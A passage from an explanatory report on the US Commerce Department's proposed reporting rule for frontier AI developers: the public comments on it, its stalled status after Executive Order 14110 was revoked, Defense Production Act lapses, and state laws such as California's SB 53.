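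Chaudhry went furthest, asking for all the raw data from red-team tests, including anomalous results, because an average can hide a rare but catastrophic failure. That is a good reason to report the full range of results. But raw data on biological weapons tests, for example, would be burdensome to review and dangerous if leaked. CCIA's concerns about burden and secrecy apply much more strongly to such data than to BIS's original proposal.

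Chaudhry also proposed a national registry of large chip clusters. It would have used the executive order's networking threshold of 100 gigabits per second instead of the 300 in BIS's rule, and so could have covered more clusters. MIRI proposed a simpler solution, which was to add a fifth topic to BIS's list covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of clusters. Cluster owners would then have known what BIS would ask about, which the list had left unclear.

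In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, pointed out another mismatch between BIS's explanation and its legal text. The four dangers on which BIS wanted red-team results appear in the preamble but not in section 702.7, and METR asked BIS to add them there. To address the email problem that CCIA had raised, METR also suggested that BIS publish an encryption key for its reporting address.

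### Thresholds and open models

CCIA asked how to count computing power but did not question its use as the basis for reporting thresholds. The think tank Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), argued for thresholds based on performance instead, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. But nobody can measure a model's performance before training it, so a performance threshold could not easily trigger the advance notice that BIS wanted.

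MIRI accepted computing power as the best measure then available, though an imperfect one, but expected that the thresholds would need to be lowered. It estimated that the computation required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the reporting threshold with an eighth of the computation two years later, and would not have to report the run. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted BIS to update the thresholds every six months to avoid covering smaller developers as the technology advanced.

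Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation worried about open-source projects, which may have no clear owner. Mozilla gave the example of an American who contributes in their free time to a project that later crosses the threshold. That contributor might not know who started the project or what was planned for it, and would have no control over it. CCIA did not mention open models, although its member Meta had released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. A company that has done this cannot fully answer BIS's question about who holds the weights.

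## What became of the rule?

BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. As of early December 2026, the agency seems to have published neither a final rule nor a notice withdrawing the proposal. The proposal may still be formally pending, but there is no sign that anyone in government is working on it.

### The revocation

After comments closed, the Biden administration had 101 days left in office. In mid-November 2024 the rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online tracker of AI laws and policies. In January 2025 BIS issued a far more ambitious AI rule, on exports of chips and model weights, but as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. For the reporting rule,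 BIS had chosen to ask for comments first, so it had to consider them before finalizing the rule.

Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of his predecessor's orders and memoranda. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify any action that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where the law allowed. The White House doesn't seem to have announced any decision from this review on the reporting rule.

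The revocation of the Biden order ended the Commerce Department's duty to require reports, but it did not withdraw BIS's proposal or repeal the DPA. It also left in place a 2012 order that gives Commerce the president's powers under section 705. BIS could therefore, in theory, still have finalised the rule. But it would have had to rewrite its explanation, which relied on the Biden order, and then defend the rule to a White House that had just revoked that order.

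No company ever owed BIS a report under section 702.7, because a proposed rule binds nobody.

### Still on the list in 2025

The best evidence that the rule survived the revocation is the spring 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda, the federal government's periodic list of rules that agencies are working on. The Trump administration released it in September 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reproduced the BIS entries, and the reporting rule was among about 40 at the "Final Rule Stage".

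The label means only that an agency's next planned step is a final rule or some other final action, not that anyone has written one. The same part of the list included an entry for rescinding the January 2025 export rule, so BIS was also using the label for repeals. The reporting rule wasn't marked as new, so BIS had probably carried it over from the previous administration's agenda, though someone may have decided to keep it.

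The fate of other rules on the list is another reason for caution. Commerce's next agenda came out in July 2026. According to a summary of its trade rules by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department had by then withdrawn at least two rules that had been at the final stage a year earlier, one on a licence exception for re-exports and one on ending tariff investigations. It had moved others to its list of long-term actions, on which it expected to do nothing for twelve months. These included a rule on checks by chip suppliers that BIS had hoped to issue in October 2025.

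The firm's summary does not mention the reporting rule, whether as pending, completed or withdrawn. This is weak evidence, because the firm covered only rules that affect international trade, and a duty on American developers to report to their own government might not count as one.

The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers actions completed since the spring 2025 edition and those still under way, so the full online version should show what became of the proposal, under RIN 0694-AJ55. The Federal Register version is much shorter. It includes only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small organisations and rules due for periodic review, so it may omit this one, which BIS had expected to affect only large technology companies.

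### Commerce's other AI rules

News that Commerce has "withdrawn" or "rescinded" an AI rule usually concerns exports. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled which countries could buy advanced American chips, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department also pulled a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Neither step affected section 702.7.

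The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing the rescission. BIS had to remove that rule formally because it was already part of its regulations, but it can leave a proposal pending. The lack of a withdrawal notice for the reporting rule is therefore very weak evidence of whether BIS still wants it.

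BIS formalised the rescission in a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. Under that rule, companies must report some information to qualify for an exclusion from certain licence requirements. But its purpose is to stop customers from getting round American export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, not to find out what American developers are training.

### The Defense Production Act keeps nearly expiring

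The proposal also relied on the DPA, which has since become much less dependable. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A few provisions are permanent, including the one on reviews of foreign investment, but section 705 is not.

Congress let the act lapse on 30 September 2025, and the lapse lasted about six weeks. It was at least the second in forty years. Since then Congress has renewed the act three times, never for as long as a year:

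| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap spending law (Public Law 119-37) | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defence authorisation act | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap spending law for 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service described the first extension in a December 2025 version of the same paper, and its *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025) gives the date of signing. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record, is one sentence that replaces the expiry date, in a long bill that also extends flood insurance and grain inspection. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. Those votes were on keeping the government open, so they are weak evidence of how much support the DPA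 has.

As of 5 December 2026, then, section 705 is in force but has six days left unless Congress extends it again.

The lapse would have been a problem for the reporting rule because the proposal set fixed dates every quarter. BIS's usual survey is a single exercise, which a short lapse might only delay. The notice due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen two weeks into the lapse, when BIS would have had difficulty compelling anyone to send it. The notice due on 15 January 2027 would fall five weeks after the current expiry date. A company could have complied anyway, but its lawyers would have had to consider whether section 705's promise of confidentiality still protected what it sent. The explicit authorisation that the Center for AI Policy wanted from Congress would also have solved this problem, if it had no expiry date.

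Congress could change section 705 when it next renews the act for a longer period. The amendments that the Congressional Research Service described in February 2026 were about other things, such as federal finance for fossil fuel companies and the duties of the committee that coordinates use of the act. One would add housing to the definition of national defence, which could matter indirectly because the dispute over BIS's authority was partly about how broadly to read that definition. A larger bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would also change how the government organises and runs its work under the act.

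### What the government can still find out

The government doesn't need the rule to ask AI developers questions. BIS sent its January 2024 survey without the rule, and could send another as long as section 705 remains in force. It still surveys other industries. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 organisations on obstacles to 3D printing in defence manufacturing.

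A new survey of AI developers could cover everything on BIS's 2024 list, and BIS could update the questions each time. But a survey would not give BIS the same advance notice as the rule, under which companies would have had to tell BIS when they planned a large training run or a new cluster. With a survey, BIS must first identify the companies to ask, and newcomers that have not yet released a model are the hardest to identify.

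The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, and by June 2026 the president had committed to a "voluntary framework" for evaluating frontier models. Such a framework could give officials test results as detailed as those BIS wanted, or more detailed if government testers examine the models themselves. But a developer can decline to take part, whereas wilfully refusing to answer a DPA survey is a crime.

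Some of the information BIS would have collected now goes to a state government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS had used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased model weights. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days.

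SB 53 overlaps with the second and third topics on BIS's list, the protection of weights and the results of safety tests. It doesn't require notice of planned training runs, or require cloud companies to report where their clusters are and how powerful they are. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires large developers to report safety incidents, within 72 hours. Because incident reports are made after something has gone wrong, they can't replace the six-month look-ahead in BIS's proposal.

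California's SB 53 exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public records law. CCIA had asked BIS for a similar exemption from FOIA, but only Congress could have granted it.

CCIA welcomed the president's voluntary framework in June 2026. In 2024 it had offered to help BIS improve a mandatory system, but the two positions are compatible. An executive order already required Commerce to collect the reports then, and CCIA was negotiating over how often and how safely Commerce would collect them. After Trump revoked that order, CCIA no longer had to choose between a heavy reporting duty and a lighter one.
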